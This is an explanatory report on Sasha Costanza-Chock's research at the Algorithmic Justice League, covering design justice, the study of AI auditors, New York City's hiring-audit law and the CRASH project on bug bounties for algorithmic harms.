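# Sasha Costanza-Chock's work at the Algorithmic Justice League

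## What was the job, and what ideas did Costanza-Chock bring to it?

Sasha Costanza-Chock is a researcher, designer and activist best known for the book *Design Justice*, which MIT Press published in 2020. From about 2020 to 2022 they worked for the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a small nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that investigates and campaigns against the harm automated systems do to people. They started as Senior Research Fellow and became Director of Research and Design. There they were first author of a study of the people who audit AI systems, co-led a project on how people harmed by algorithms could report the harm, and took part in a campaign against the US tax agency's use of facial recognition.

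### The Algorithmic Justice League

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, founded the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) in 2016 while she was a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. According to AJL's *Our Mission* page, face-analysis software had trouble detecting her face during a graduate school project, but not the faces of her lighter-skinned classmates. It also detected a face she had drawn on her palm. She finished the project wearing a white mask. AJL has combined research, art and advocacy ever since. Buolamwini has published tests of commercial software, performed a spoken-word poem about AI's failures and testified before Congress.

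AJL owes much of its reputation to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that began as Buolamwini's master's thesis. They tested commercial programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that label a photographed face as male or female. To compare error rates by gender and skin type together, Buolamwini first had to build a new benchmark of photographs of men and women with a range of skin tones. In the starkest result, some software misclassified Black women about 35 percent of the time and white men about 1 percent, according to *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI*, an article by the Rockefeller Foundation, one of AJL's funders. A follow-up by Buolamwini and the researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji also tested Amazon's software. Amazon disputed the research, and more than 70 researchers defended it. The National Institute of Standards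 and Technology, a US government laboratory, then also reported racial, gender and age bias in facial recognition algorithms.

*Gender Shades* is an example of an algorithmic audit. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, define an audit as an evaluation of an automated system against specific criteria, with findings that go to the system's owner, to the public or to someone such as a regulator or a court. They sort audits by the auditor's tie to the company:

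- In a first-party audit, the company's own staff do the work. They can see a great deal but seldom publish. One exception came to light in 2018, when Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.
- In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor. ORCAA, a consultancy, audited the candidate-screening firm HireVue in this way, and HireVue drew criticism for putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.
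- In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company. The news organization ProPublica did one on a score that courts use to predict reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. *Gender Shades* belongs here too.

Costanza-Chock explained in Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?* that third-party auditors are the ones who share their findings publicly, but that they also have the least access to the system under investigation.

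### Titles, dates and colleagues

In 2020 MIT announced that Costanza-Chock would become a research scientist on July 1. The MIT Media Lab's notice, *Sasha Costanza-Chock joins the Media Lab and Department of Urban Studies + Planning*, already gives their title at AJL as Senior Research Fellow. The speaker's biography for *Design Justice*, an online Data & Society talk on April 29, 2020, lists half a dozen affiliations but not AJL. The fellowship may therefore have begun that spring or early summer, though such biographies are often incomplete. Costanza-Chock was in any case involved with AJL by March, when they performed in *Voicing Erasure*, its spoken-word piece about speech recognition.

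Costanza-Chock was AJL's Director of Research and Design by February 2022. The International Communication Association's *Digital Alchemy*, a podcast from the time when the tax agency dropped its facial recognition plan, gives them that title, as does USENIX's *Sasha Costanza-Chock*, a speaker's page for a security conference early that year. They probably moved from AJL to the nonprofit One Project within months. A later profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists them as One Project's Head of Research & Sensemaking, and the file name of its portrait photograph includes "OneProject" and the date September 21, 2022. The speakers' list for the Socialism 2026 conference still gives them that post. AJL has kept a connection with them, listing them as Senior Research Advisor on its *Harms Resources* page and as Director of Research Emeritus on its team list. None of these sources gives the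 exact day either main post began or ended.

In Microsoft Research's *Just Tech* podcast of April 13, 2022, Costanza-Chock said their role was to "lead up our research efforts" and, for the moment, product design. Few nonprofits have a product design arm. AJL was a small team "in start-up mode" and was still hiring directors for other functions.

Buolamwini, the founder, spoke for the organization publicly, in Congress, in the press and in the documentary *Coded Bias*. Camille François had worked on online disinformation; according to USENIX's *Camille Francois*, she had been chief innovation officer at the firm Graphika and before that a principal researcher at Google. She and Buolamwini met at a Rockefeller Foundation retreat in Bellagio, Italy, where they had the idea of adapting the bug bounty, a reward that companies pay to outsiders who find security flaws, to algorithmic harm. They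 and Costanza-Chock led the resulting project, Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH). The Algorithmic Justice League's page for CRASH lists Raji as Algorithmic Harms Research Fellow and Josh Kenway as Bug Bounty Research Fellow.

Bylines give a rough guide to who did what. Costanza-Chock is listed first on the auditor study, followed by Emma Harvey, Raji, Martha Czernuszenko and Buolamwini, and third on AJL's report about bounties, after Kenway and François. AJL had a separate policy director, Tawana Petty, a poet and organizer from Detroit who had worked against police use of facial recognition there. It is unclear how long her time as director overlapped with Costanza-Chock's.

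### Design justice

Costanza-Chock gave Microsoft Research a two-part definition of design justice. It is a framework for analyzing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups of people, and especially whether a design reproduces or challenges what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins calls the matrix of domination. It is also a community of practice whose members want a more equitable distribution of those benefits and burdens, more meaningful participation in design decisions, and recognition for the design traditions that community-based, Indigenous and diasporic groups already have.

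Costanza-Chock says in nearly every interview that the term "design justice" isn't their own. It comes from the Design Justice Network, which grew out of a workshop at the Allied Media Conference, a yearly gathering of media makers and organizers in Detroit. About 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organizers drafted a set of principles there in 2015 (Costanza-Chock said 2016 in the Data & Society talk, but 2015 elsewhere). The participants were reacting against slogans such as "design for good", which didn't specify whose good the designer had in mind. The ten principles that resulted include putting a design's impact on a community above the designer's intentions, treating the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert, and looking for what already works in a community before proposing anything new.

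Collins introduced the matrix of domination in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) to describe race, class and gender as interlocking systems of oppression, and she acknowledged that other systems shape other people's lives. Costanza-Chock adds ableism and settler colonialism. The idea is closely related to intersectionality, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw proposed in 1989. One case she discussed concerned Black women who accused General Motors of discrimination. The court saw no discrimination against women, since the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. It did not recognize a claim specific to Black women. To explain the idea to computer science students at MIT, Costanza-Chock drew it as a space with class, gender and race as its three axes. Everyone has a position in that space, and some positions make it harder to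 advance.

A software audit that checks gender and race separately can miss high error rates for people in a particular combination of the two. Suppose a classifier is tested on equal numbers of people from four groups, and it gets 1 percent of white men wrong, 5 percent of white women, 5 percent of Black men and 35 percent of Black women. An auditor who looks only at gender would find error rates of 3 percent for men and 20 percent for women. An auditor who looks only at race would find 3 percent for white people and 20 percent for Black people. Neither auditor would find the 35 percent error rate for Black women. In a 2018 essay, *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock called such single-axis audits insufficient and cited Buolamwini's work as an example of what should replace them. Design justice and AJL therefore already agreed on this point about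 two years before Costanza-Chock took the job.

Their agreement was less obvious on process, where the requirements of design justice are most demanding. Costanza-Chock distinguishes community-led design from what they call extractive design, in which a consultant for a large brand runs a workshop or a few focus groups in a community and takes the ideas back to headquarters. The company may later sell a new product to the same people. Community members take part, but the consultant and the brand get most of the benefit. In community-led design, the community directs the process, and people with design or engineering skills support it. Costanza-Chock once called their own MIT course "codesign", partly because the word would not alarm the administration, but has since largely dropped the term because it covers both kinds of design.

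### The airport scanner

The 2018 essay opens with Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, going through airport security in Detroit on the way home in June 2017. They had to enter a millimeter wave scanner, a booth where the passenger stands with raised arms while a sensor spins around them. Before the scan, the operator looks at the passenger and presses a button for male or female. The software then compares the passenger's body shape with a statistical norm for the chosen sex, and marks any part that deviates too far with a yellow block on an outline of a body. Costanza-Chock's chest set off the alarm if the operator chose "male", and their groin did if the operator chose "female". An alarm leads to a physical search, and the rules call for an officer of the passenger's own gender, which again left Costanza-Chock with two options that didn't fit. That day a male officer came over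 to do the search, but a female colleague stopped him and asked what Costanza-Chock preferred.

The software worked as designed in this sequence, correctly measuring how far a body departs from a typical male or a typical female one. A manufacturer could collect more scans to estimate both norms more precisely and spare most passengers a false alarm. But a traveler who fits neither norm would still trigger one, perhaps more reliably than before. Because such travelers are few, their false alarms would barely affect the average error rate. To remove the problem, someone would have to change the step that makes the operator choose between two norms, and accuracy scores are not relevant to whether the operator should have to choose.

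The scanners also burden people who aren't trans. In the Data & Society talk, Costanza-Chock said the scanners tend to flag Black women's hairstyles, the headwraps of Sikh men and Muslim women, and prostheses. What happens next depends on who the traveler is, which is an example of the matrix of domination. Costanza-Chock expected embarrassment and a pat-down, and wrote that white skin, US citizenship and an MIT post protected them from anything worse, such as detention or deportation.

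By the same reasoning, Costanza-Chock said in 2022 that AJL aimed to shift the vocabulary from bias to harm. Their example was the risk score that some US courts consult when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. Some researchers want to make the score less biased, while others ask why the courts lock up so many people who have not been convicted of anything. Costanza-Chock sides with the second group, because a fairer score would not answer that question. But they favor collecting better data for software that looks for skin cancer, which works worse on darker skin because its training images show mostly white skin. They also consider it a harm in itself to impose a system on people without their consent, even when the system is accurate and treats every group alike.

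Costanza-Chock supports hiring more diverse designers and thinks it would make products more inclusive, but gives two reasons why it isn't enough. The first is that professional designers tend to design for a default user who is white, male, able-bodied and college-educated, even when they are none of these things themselves. The scanner illustrates this well, since a trans engineer told to refine the male and female norms would still have produced a machine with two buttons. The second reason is that staff of any background work toward the company's goals. In an interview that Baker, Bunting and Krishna (2022) published as *Collaborative Book Review*, Costanza-Chock imagined a technology industry that became thoroughly diverse, kept its goals and wrecked the planet anyway. Only the second reason depends on Costanza-Chock's view of capitalism, so readers who don't share that view have less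 reason to accept it.

### Who speaks for the community?

Critics have challenged the community-led ideal itself. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that design justice in a corporate setting "can almost be seen as an oxymoron" because the commercial logic behind machine learning products is extractive. On this view, inviting affected people to participate changes little and may do harm. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, warns of "participation washing", in which a company uses consultation to make a bad product look respectable, and of researchers who exploit participants' unpaid work. *Building New Clubhouses* (2024), a paper on technology design with refugee and migrant women, notes that the designer almost always initiates the participation, and that talk of participation can hide the designer's own agenda.

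Costanza-Chock makes much of this complaint about extractive design themselves. They propose that, before work starts, the designers and the community organization write and sign a plain-language agreement on who attends meetings, who makes decisions, who will own and maintain the result, and how they will tell the story of the project afterward. Researchers should join existing groups and find out what those groups need before proposing a question of their own. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), which applies the framework to power plants, adds a right to opt out or to rethink the project from the ground up. Costanza-Chock conceded to Baker and colleagues that no object will dismantle the matrix of domination by itself, and they treat companies, like universities and governments, as flawed institutions that people can still pressure.

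A signed agreement deals reasonably well with ownership and unpaid work. It doesn't show that the organization signing it speaks for everyone the system affects, and Costanza-Chock offers no test for that. This gap matters more at AJL than it would in a neighborhood design project, because often there is no organization to sign with. People whom an algorithm has turned down for a job or a loan mostly don't know one another, and, as the Rockefeller Foundation article points out, some may not know that an algorithm has harmed them.

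## What did the study of AI auditors find, and do its recommendations follow?

AJL's study of AI auditors, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, appeared in June 2022 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. By then companies were using the word "audit" as a selling point, though it had no settled meaning. The hiring-software company pymetrics, for instance, had marketed an audit as "third-party" although it funded the audit and several of its employees co-wrote it. AJL's page for the paper lists only Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini as authors, and a 2023 version adds two more. Neither version specifies what each author contributed.

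### Who answered

The researchers began with a catalog of 438 people and 189 organizations that audit AI systems or do closely related work. They then held ten interviews: four with people who audit their own company's systems, four with people at firms that sell audits, one with a journalist, and one with Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In September and October 2021 they ran an anonymous online survey, which 152 people answered. Of these, 57 were invited from the catalog, and 95 came through a link later shared on social media and in AJL's newsletter. Only 56 respondents had personally worked on an audit.

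The sample was a friendly one, since subscribers to AJL's newsletter probably already think AI needs more oversight. Ninety-six respondents called themselves researchers and 65 advocates (they could choose several roles), while three were regulators. Ninety lived in the United States, and auditors in Africa, Asia and South America sent one response each. The survey's headline figure, that 95 percent want the law to require audits, is therefore weak evidence about opinion in the industry. It is also unclear whom the figure covers. The paper's charts present it as a share of all 152 respondents, but the discussion attributes it to both auditors and non-auditors in one place and only to auditors in another. Without a separate count for auditors, it is safer to assume the figure covers all respondents.

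Most of the figures on what auditors do come from 43 to 46 people, so one person's answer shifts a figure by about two percentage points. The bias in the sample makes the findings more believable, though, because people who favor audits have a reason to make their own look good, yet much of what they reported was unflattering.

### What auditors check, and what happens next

Auditors examine a system's data more often than they examine the institution that uses it. Of 46 auditors, 78 percent said they assess a system's accuracy and fairness on training or sample data, while 52 percent said they check whether people have a decent way to report harm or appeal a decision. Only 7 percent use a standardized framework and set of tools, so two audits of the same product may have little in common.

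Most auditors (74 percent) said they test fairness for more groups than the law protects, but age, race and sex were the only protected categories that more than half said they consider. About 65 percent said they look at combinations of categories, which the researchers couldn't verify because so few auditors shared their work. When the researchers asked pymetrics about transgender and intersex applicants, its chief science officer, Alex Vaughan, replied that the law doesn't require clients to test for very small groups and that the samples are too small anyway. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, worried that adjusting an algorithm for a combination such as race and sex might itself count as unlawful unequal treatment. These obstacles are real, and because of them audits leave out people like those the airport scanner kept flagging.

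Auditors also have little power to get the problems they find fixed. Of 43 who answered, 28 (65 percent) lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 couldn't require changes before launch. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the company didn't make. The largest barrier is getting a company to agree to an audit at all. Several interviewees attributed companies' reluctance to lawyers. A company that hasn't looked for discrimination can say it didn't know about it, which Whittaker called "maintaining plausible deniability around harm".

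### Six recommendations

Four of the paper's six recommendations have broad support in the survey, though sometimes for less than the paper asks:

1. Require independent audits, against clearly defined standards, of both the companies that sell AI systems and those that use them. Respondents ranked a legal requirement first among 13 policy options. They agreed less on the details: 53 percent would require audits only for high-stakes systems and 42 percent for all. They also split 47 to 53 on whether the law should define an audit or only give guidelines.
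2. Notify people when an algorithm makes decisions about them. This came second in the ranking. The researchers go further and want a right to opt out and to appeal, since notice is of limited use to someone who can't contest the decision.
3. Disclose the key findings. Some 82 percent want the law to require this, but when the survey asked 43 auditors for a link to their process, seven gave any documentation and four gave results. Many cited confidentiality agreements.
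4. Take account of real harm, including through standard harm incident reporting. Respondents ranked such reporting third. Of 46 auditors, 35 percent didn't know of it or left it out of their audits, and another 30 percent didn't treat it as critical. One in-house auditor warned that their company already had a reporting system, which hadn't solved the problem.

The third recommendation follows best from the evidence. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, told the researchers that clients wouldn't hire her if she insisted on publishing. One auditor can't fix that, because clients can hire a more discreet one, but a law would bind them all. The researchers also argue that openness earns trust, noting that the auditors respondents named as "best in class" had all published audits. This argument is weaker because two of those named, Buolamwini and Raji, co-wrote the study, and AJL's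 newsletter helped recruit the respondents.

Recommendation five asks regulators and companies to involve the people most at risk directly in audits, and refers readers to Costanza-Chock's book and to design justice practitioners for the method. The survey found little documentation of this practice and limited demand for it. Nineteen of 46 auditors (41 percent) called such involvement critical, and only two linked to documentation of it, though confidentiality may explain why some did not. An internal audit lead at a social media company had attended many sticky-note workshops and seen them lead to a few product tweaks, but said of the ideas raised there, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code". Whittaker described "taking the train down there, and sitting with folks", which is slower work than holding a town hall meeting.

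Her answer addresses only half of the problem. Spending time with people should give an auditor a much better account of what is going wrong, but it doesn't oblige the company to act on it. Another in-house auditor said that their company had met civil society groups, and had also fired employees who opposed its contracts with US immigration enforcement. Design justice is concerned with who decides, so recommendation five needs the enforcement powers that most auditors in the survey lacked. "Involve" is also a weaker word than "community-led". The researchers acknowledge that the study concentrated on professional auditors and didn't systematically include people doing community-based audits, so recommendation five rests more on their own commitments than on their data.

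The same is true of the sixth recommendation, to formalize the evaluation of auditors and consider accrediting them. Accreditation was among the least popular options, and 75 respondents ranked it last. Since something had to come last, this doesn't show that they opposed it, but it is weak support for the recommendation. The researchers kept the idea because of what they heard about the quality of audits. O'Neil feared that technically able but naive auditors "could be taken in" by narrow audits that companies use to game the process. The researchers also acknowledge that accreditation could become a rubber stamp, or shut out the journalists and community groups who have exposed some of the worst systems, which is presumably why the recommendation includes the word "potentially".

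Accreditation would leave another weakness in place, because an accredited auditor could still be selected, paid or employed by the company under audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which looks for lessons in older kinds of auditing, points to auditors compromised by such ties.

### The Olay audit

AJL had a chance to apply such standards itself in 2021, when the skincare brand Olay commissioned an audit of its Skin Advisor, a web tool that recommends products from a selfie. According to Olay's *03 Steps to #DecodeTheBias*, the brand engaged ORCAA, AJL's audit partner, and Buolamwini provided expertise throughout. The tool was less accurate for the youngest and oldest users and slightly less accurate for people with darker skin. Olay said it had begun adding more varied images to its data. Its account doesn't mention Costanza-Chock, and neither do two trade press reports, AdExchanger's *Olay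 launches campaign to elevate diverse female coders and fight algorithmic bias* and Cosmetics Business' *Olay joins Algorithmic Justice League to fight racial bias in beauty AI*.

The audit did well on disclosure, since Olay published the unflattering findings and offered readers the full report. ORCAA, which did the audit, had also done the HireVue audit, which was confidential. That two audits by the same firm differed this way is a good argument for recommendation three.

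The Olay audit did less well on independence. It was a second-party audit and part of an advertising campaign, and AdExchanger reported that Buolamwini appeared in Olay's television spots and print ads. The findings may still be right, but an outsider would want someone else to confirm that the new data fixed the problem. Olay's summary describes the problem as one of accuracy, credits experts, and doesn't mention users or community groups helping to choose what to test, so the audit was fairly conventional by the standard of recommendation five.

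### The case against relying on audits

In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued that lawmakers should not make audits the main remedy in AI policy. It adopted the distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits from AJL's study, and it credited outside audits such as *Gender Shades* with spurring public campaigns.

Nobody has agreed on what an audit should look for. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase so broad that the consultancy Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods. Whoever defines the audit can limit it to the issues that threaten the company least. The institute preferred inspections like the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago, which tested an algorithm against a specific legal rule.

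Audits also regulate procedure. A company can do the paperwork, treat it as a routine expense and keep the product, while politicians lose interest in banning some uses outright. The institute expected community participation to become another formality that would lend the company legitimacy and give more work to the people it had harmed. In-house teams are not secure either. AJL's study listed Twitter's machine learning ethics team among its examples of internal auditors, and within months of publication Elon Musk had taken over the company and the team was gone.

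AJL's survey supports much of this, especially the finding that companies ignore auditors' recommendations, but the researchers concluded from it that the law should give auditors more force. The claim that audits crowd out stronger rules is harder to assess. AJL promoted audits while it campaigned against the US tax agency's use of facial recognition, which shows that one organization can do both but not whether a legislature will.

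### New York City makes audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a trial of the AJL proposals. The City Council passed it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then the city's commissioner for consumer and worker protection, told the council that an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. As written, the law covers much of the first three recommendations.

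The audit centers on the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants that the tool advances, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and meet the audit requirement, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

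For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although by an industry estimate more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap doesn't show how many companies broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company with no published audit is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation that *Null Compliance* (2024) calls "null compliance".

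Of the audits that did appear, 53 percent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, so an audit that looked only at sex would have missed them. The city's law also requires figures on combinations of race and sex, the kind of test that Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini had argued for.

Missing data often made the calculation unreliable. In 83 percent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the example above another 50 people applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 0.27, and their impact ratio about 0.53. If the tool advanced all 50, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues tested the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that in the worst case 70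 percent of the impact ratios could have fallen below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Some audits had little connection to anyone's hiring, including one kind that used scores from a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit containing little or none of its own data. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably shared the same analyses. Pooling can hide the fact that a tool disadvantages a group in one job and favors it in another. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

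The law also covers too few kinds of discrimination. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit limited to sex and race wouldn't test for age discrimination. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell compliance services and built software for these audits, also found problems with the groups covered, the metrics and the reliability of the data (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). New York's lawmakers defined an audit too narrowly, as O'Neil had told AJL's researchers she feared lawmakers would.

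Enforcement was weaker still. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city agency when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) recounts that the agency reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also placed test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls about hiring tools never reached the agency.

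The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since come under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has a larger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and it advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making regulators seem active, but the warning is plausible. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

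New York's experience supports much of the AI Now Institute's prediction about box-ticking. It is a poorer test of AJL's full proposal, because the city left out harm reports, the involvement of affected people and any duty to fix what an audit finds. AJL had said in its study that regulators would need to make sure audits lead to change.

The European Union's AI Act could provide a second test, since it places duties on "high-risk" systems, including recruitment software. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argued that audits by researchers and civil society would need to supplement the Act. Evidence on how the duties work will take a while. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

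## How were people harmed by algorithms meant to report it and get redress?

Most of the auditors in AJL's survey did not treat harm reports as a critical part of an audit. AJL had its own project on such reports, CRASH, which grew out of the conversation between Buolamwini and François at Bellagio. The Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted them there, funded the idea. According to the foundation's grant notice, *New Venture Fund* (2020), the money was for a "participatory platform" where individuals and companies could identify and address algorithmic harms. AJL first called it the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project, using security researchers' term for a software flaw, but soon changed the name to one that refers to communities and harms.

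The Algorithmic Justice League's *Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH) Project* page lists three aims for the project, which Buolamwini, François and Costanza-Chock co-led. To prevent harm, they would study whether bounties, audits and education could get companies to build better systems. To help people report harm, they would study reporting systems and ways to expose bias. To help people get redress, they would prototype ways of passing each report to someone who could act on it. Their team included researchers and a lead community organizer, Eshe Shukura.

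### One teacher's complaint

One of AJL's examples is a teacher who loses their job after an automated assessment tool gives them a low rating. AJL asks how such a person would know that bias was the cause, and how they could prove it, but doesn't take the story further. As an illustration, a working system would have to get the teacher through four steps:

1. The teacher finds out that software produced the rating. A dismissal letter might mention only poor performance, so this depends on the school being open about it or on a law that requires notice.
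2. The teacher gathers evidence. A low rating proves little by itself, since the tool might be right. The teacher needs to know how the tool calculates ratings, or how it rated colleagues, and the school and the software company hold that information.
3. The report reaches someone who can use it. A lawyer could contest the dismissal, a journalist could look for similar cases, and an organizer could bring the affected teachers together.
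4. The school or the company has to respond. Without a law, a court or public pressure behind it, a report may just sit in a database.

Security researchers already had routines for the last two steps, which is why CRASH started with them. In a bug bounty, a company announces which of its systems outsiders may test, then checks each report, pays for it and fixes the flaw. Google, Starbucks and the US Department of Defense run bug bounties, often through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd.

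### The bounty report

In January 2022 AJL published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study by Kenway, François and colleagues of whether bug bounties could work for algorithmic harm. The study drew on published research, the history of how hackers disclose flaws, and interviews with practitioners, including HackerOne's chief executive and its chief technology officer, and the security researchers who ran a scheme called Hack the Pentagon.

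Costanza-Chock's part in the writing is unclear. The report lists five authors, but Columbia University credited it to Kenway and François alone when it announced a launch event. Raji had presented findings from the research at the Mozilla Festival, according to Biometric Update's *Use bug bounty to tackle biometric algorithm bias*. Costanza-Chock's role in presenting the conclusions is better documented. In their February 2022 talk, *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*, François and Costanza-Chock used what they called a "design justice lens" to assess what people working on algorithmic harm and people running bounties could learn from each other.

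The report breaks a bounty scheme into a set of design choices. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, later used the same set to analyze every bias bounty they could find. The first, which Twitter held in 2021, is also the report's case study.

| Choice | Options | Twitter's contest |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Only organizations that agree to it, or any organization | Twitter's own |
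| Pay | No money, a bounty, a contract or a salary | Prizes for five winners |
| Disclosure | Researchers publish after a set time, coordinate with the company, or may not publish | After a set time |
| Participants | Anyone, or invited researchers | Anyone with a HackerOne account |
| Management | A bounty platform, the company, or both | Both |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited | One week |
| Scope | A few systems and kinds of flaw, or all of them | One image-cropping algorithm |
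| Access | Public tools only, or extra access such as code | Model and code |

The teacher's school would probably never volunteer for such a scheme, so the first choice matters most for the teacher. A scheme that accepts reports about unwilling organizations could take the case, but no agreement would require the school to respond.

### Twitter's contest

Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs for previews around the point it predicted would draw the eye. In 2020 many users complained that it was racially biased. Twitter ran its own tests, published the results and the code, and withdrew part of the tool. Rumman Chowdhury, whose team at Twitter worked on the ethics of machine learning, then proposed a contest. She had had the idea three years earlier at the hacker conference DEF CON, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm*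 (2021). The contest accepted entries from July 30 to August 6, 2021. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) called the contest a "one-off" and warned that the company's regular security bounty would reject reports of bias.

Entrants had to submit a written account of a harm, with code that reproduced it. Four judges gave each entry a base score for the type of harm, then multiplied it based on factors such as severity, the number of people affected and whether the entrant had looked at several aspects of identity together. First prize was $3,500 of the $7,000 in total prize money.

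Contestants did find problems that Twitter had missed. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the graduate student Bogdan Kulynych found that the algorithm favored faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter or warmer in skin tone. The company Halt AI found that the algorithm cropped out elderly and disabled people. Another entry concerned Arabic writing. This week of outside work was useful because Twitter's critics had mostly talked about race and gender.

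AJL's researchers saw "potentially wide-reaching value" in the contest but had several complaints, which Kucenko and colleagues summarize. Twitter gave no reward or recognition to the users who had first raised the problem. It didn't publish the winners' scores, so nobody else could see how its scoring worked in practice. It also took little risk, because it had already published the algorithm's flaws and partly withdrawn it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch similarly said that the algorithms behind Twitter's timeline and advertising mattered more and stayed closed to outsiders.

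Entries earned more points when a harm affected more people, so entrants had less reason to look for harm to small groups. AJL's researchers gave trans people as an example. The harm from the airport scanner would also have scored badly on numbers. The judges rewarded work on combinations of identities, such as race and gender together, as Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini would have wanted. But each added characteristic makes the group smaller, so the points for affecting more people partly canceled this reward.

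### Why bounties fit harm poorly

A security flaw lets someone do what a system's owner has forbidden, and the owner can confirm it by repeating the steps. Harm is harder to establish. Whether the teacher's rating is harmful depends on what the school does with it, and people can disagree about how serious that is. Bias can be defined narrowly enough to avoid this dispute. Kucenko and colleagues describe a scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which a "bias hunter" submits a group for which a model makes too many errors, along with a better model for that group. The payment can depend on the size of the group and of the improvement. The scheme would reward someone who made the teacher's rating more accurate, but not someone who objected that a school shouldn't dismiss people based on a formula.

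Companies also have less reason to listen to reports of biased algorithms than to reports of security flaws. A security flaw threatens the company itself, while the people a biased algorithm harms are often not the company's paying customers, as Kayser-Bril pointed out. Kenway and colleagues found that companies in bounty schemes usually have a right to keep a report secret, and that the intermediary platforms tend to favor the companies because the companies pay them. A school or software company with that right could accept the teacher's report and keep it secret.

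Kenway and colleagues describe pay in bounty schemes as ranging "from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. That rule makes sense for a company that wants to fix each flaw once, but it is wrong for discrimination, where a tenth teacher with the same complaint helps to show a pattern.

Finally, bounties favor technical skill over experience of harm. *Everyday algorithm auditing* made this objection in 2021, while Twitter was announcing its contest, noting that such schemes rely heavily on people with the expertise to detect bias. Later contests support the objection. The US Department of Defense ran one in 2024 that required no coding experience, and a security professional, Keith Hoodlet, won. He showed that a chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit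 that Chowdhury leads, offered beginners' categories and an essay prize, but most of its winners also had technical or quantitative backgrounds. Software can lower the barrier somewhat. *End-User Audits* describes a tool that takes a small number of judgments from a non-technical user and estimates how that user would judge a system's other outputs, so that the user can lead an investigation of the whole system.

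Kenway and colleagues wanted to keep the way bounty platforms build a community by sharing tools and teaching materials, provided that the community also includes people from outside computer science and pays them fairly. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who investigate companies without permission and, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), a guarantee of some form of public disclosure. They warned that a company needs a "digestive system" to assess reports and act on them, and that few clear practices existed for extending bounties beyond security. Among existing bounties of this kind, Rockstar Games had offered them for errors in software that flags cheats, and Google and Facebook had offered them for misuse of data.

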